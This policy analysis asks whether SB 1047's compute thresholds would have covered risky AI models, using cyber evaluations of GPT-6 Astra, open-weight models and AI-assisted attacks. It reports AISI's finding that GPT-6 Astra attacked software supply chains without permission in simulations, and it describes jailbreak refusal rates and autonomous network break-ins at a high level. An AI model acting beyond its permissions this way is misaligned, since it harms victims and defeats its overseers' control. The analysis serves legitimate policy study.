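| Group | Low estimates | Central estimates | High estimates |
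|---|---|---|---|
| Covered and risky | Grok 4 | Claude Opus 4, Grok 4 | Claude Opus 4, Grok 4, GPT-5 |
| Covered, no good evidence of risk | Grok 3 | Grok 3 | Grok 3, GPT-4.5 |
| Not covered but risky | Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 | GPT-5 | none |
| Not covered, no good evidence of risk | DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.5 | DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.5 | DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |

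Ordinary estimation error is enough to change which models SB 1047 would have covered. The bill would have missed two of the three risky models if the low estimates are right, and covered all three but also GPT-4.5 if the high ones are right.

Compute is unknown for five of the eight risky models in the table: ChatGPT agent, Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.6 Sol and the two GPT-6 models. SB 1047 would have covered all eight if these five exceeded 10^26 operations and the high estimates for the others are right, but only Grok 4 if all five fell below that threshold and the low estimates are right. Neither extreme is likely, but public information doesn't rule out either one.

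Grok 3 is the only model that the thresholds clearly cover but that lacks good evidence of risk, and it is a weak example of over-inclusion. xAI didn't publish a danger rating when it released the model, so the evidence may be missing because the model didn't get the testing that SB 1047 would have required.

A video generator would be a better example. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3 probably took more than 10^25 operations to train, and SB 1047 didn't limit its definition of a covered model to those that produce text. The developer of a later video generator that passed 10^26 would have had all the bill's duties, even though the model probably couldn't help anyone culture a virus.

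The classification also depends on how high the bar for risk is set. If a model counts as risky only when its developer rated it Critical or it broke into a well-defended network by itself, only the two GPT-6 models qualify. All seven models with compute estimates then count as harmless. This eliminates the known misses, but it makes Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4 cases of over-inclusion along with Grok 3.

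### The GPT-6 models and the UK's hardest test

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI treated as Critical for cybersecurity, because its preliminary test results were strong enough that the company could not rule out that level. According to SecurityWeek, the model found two previously unknown flaws by itself during one evaluation, broke out of a web browser's protected environment, and combined several flaws to take full control of a hardened operating system.

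*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by the security company Irregular, also found a large jump, though a less complete one. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved a challenge in the most difficult category.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the most demanding public test so far. Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range, has no deliberately planted way in and stronger security than its earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended company, which Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that specialists reviewed the network's design for weaknesses. Both GPT-6 models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

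Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The test was easier than a real attack because AISI had turned off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

Despite these serious qualifications, the result is still relevant to SB 1047, because a developer has to test a model without safeguards to learn what someone who stole it could do. Safeguards do reduce the risk from ordinary users. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would still have a 59 percent chance of getting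 at least one answer. OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts suspicious users, so the real chance should be lower.

A simulated break-in also doesn't cause $500 million of damage. To cause a critical harm, an attacker would have to get into something like a power company and then shut down or wreck equipment. But a model that can reliably break in for the price of a dinner is much closer to the bill's definition than any model of 2024. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded by urging organizations to reassess their resilience now.

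AISI also found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This is relevant to another category of harm in the bill, which covers models acting with limited human oversight.

SB 1047 would probably have covered these models, though OpenAI hasn't published the figures needed to confirm it. In 2025 Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to take more training compute than GPT-4.5, which would put it above 6.4 × 10^25 operations but not necessarily above the threshold of 10^26. OpenAI could certainly afford to cross the threshold. Epoch AI projected that the company would spend about $9 billion on computing for research and development in 2025, and a run of 10^26 operations costs roughly 1 to 2 percent of that. However, the same argument would have suggested that the bill covered GPT-5, and it probably didn't.

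Computing capacity has kept growing since then. Epoch AI says the largest known AI data center, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. If each performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the site could perform 10^26 operations in about four days. A leading developer can now cross the threshold easily, so when it trains a model below the threshold, it is choosing how to use its computing power.

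### Chinese open-weight models

The leading open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, come from China. AISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as the best closed models of four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 also trailed the leading US models. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

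None of these models has a reliable public compute figure, but their compute can be roughly estimated from earlier models. If DeepSeek's training compute grew four- or fivefold each year after DeepSeek-V3, a model from July 2026 would have used between 3 × 10^25 and 4.2 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI estimates 3.6 × 10^25 for GLM-4-Plus, an older model from Z.ai, though it inferred that figure from benchmark scores. SB 1047 would therefore probably have covered none of the three Chinese models from mid-2026. Even if one of them had crossed the thresholds, California might have struggled to enforce the law against a developer in Beijing.

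It is less clear whether they belong among the risky models. They were a few months behind the frontier and well short of GPT-6 Astra, and AISI warned that its results didn't predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the big jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attacks.

If the gap stays at six or seven months, an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills by about April 2027. On the same growth assumptions, DeepSeek's training compute would then be between 8.4 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26 operations. A model that anyone can download and that can break into a well-defended network might therefore be above or below the bill's compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

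### Cheap open models in real attacks

Attackers are already using models less capable than the best ones. The NCSC, which described AI-assisted attacks in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, reported in November 2026 that they had risen markedly since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that attackers connect a language model to software that security professionals use to test their own defenses, and the model then searches for weaknesses and exploits them. The costs are low because attackers can use "cheap, capable open models" or buy access to closed models from illegal resellers.

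The thresholds look under-inclusive here, because many of the open models were probably trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. But the bill's bar was mass casualties or $500 million of damage from attacks on critical infrastructure, and the NCSC gave no damage figures. Artex, one of the attack tools, was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. Neither report describes harm close to the bill's bar.

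SB 1047's definition of harm included a "series of cyberattacks", so the damage from many smaller attacks might be added together. Ten thousand attacks that each cost a victim $50,000 would do $500 million of damage. But a court would probably not treat thousands of break-ins by unrelated criminals as a series, and most of the victims would not be critical infrastructure.

The NCSC also said that the tools gave attackers no capability that a typical attacker would lack, that none of the weaknesses were new, and that standard security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. A prosecutor could still argue that a model materially enables the harm if it checks a whole system for weaknesses within minutes, even though an attacker could have done each check by hand. The NCSC partly supports that argument, because it said the tools make attackers faster, cheaper and more thorough.

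Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos found no detectable increase between June and September 2026 in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. The second poll came just as the NCSC began to see more attacks, so it would have missed most of the later rise. Surveys of individuals may also miss attacks on companies.

On this evidence, the thresholds missed models that help people commit a lot of ordinary crime, but none of those models is known to have caused a critical harm. Attackers also used illegally resold access to closed models, some of which may have been large enough for SB 1047 to cover. Better tests before release might have led to stronger safeguards, but the compute threshold could not have stopped the sale of stolen accounts.

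### How many models will cross 10^26?

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* reports that two public models had passed 10^26 operations by April 2025. It forecasts a median of 81 such models by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent interval of 45 to 148.

The forecast starts with the total computing power available for AI, which it assumes will grow about 4.1-fold a year. It allocates 40 percent of that to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. It then assumes that each year's largest training run uses between 5 and 50 percent of the computing power allocated to training, and divides the rest among smaller models in the pattern seen from 2017 to 2023.

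In that pattern, each tenfold range of model sizes receives about ten times as much total compute as the range below it. Each model in the higher range also needs about ten times as much, so every range contains roughly the same number of models. Suppose each range gains 15 models a year. If the largest run takes 10^27 operations, about 15 new models that year exceed 10^26. If the largest takes 10^28, about 30 do. This explains why a fixed threshold covers more models each year as the largest run grows, while the forecast for models within a factor of ten of the largest run stays at about 14 to 16 a year.

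Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. It counts each large training run once, so several models built on the same base count as one. Under SB 1047, a developer could have owed separate duties for each new covered model.

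Too little information is public to tell which scenario is right. Only three models in the first table have estimates above 10^26, and the one for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, although it says frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest run should have reached about 3 × 10^27 by then. Developers have most likely trained larger models without disclosing how much compute they used, though Anthropic's statement about its 2026 models suggests that fewer models have passed 10^26 than the trend implies.

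The forecasts also count models worldwide, including video generators and models that no one offers in California, so they overstate how many SB 1047 would have covered.
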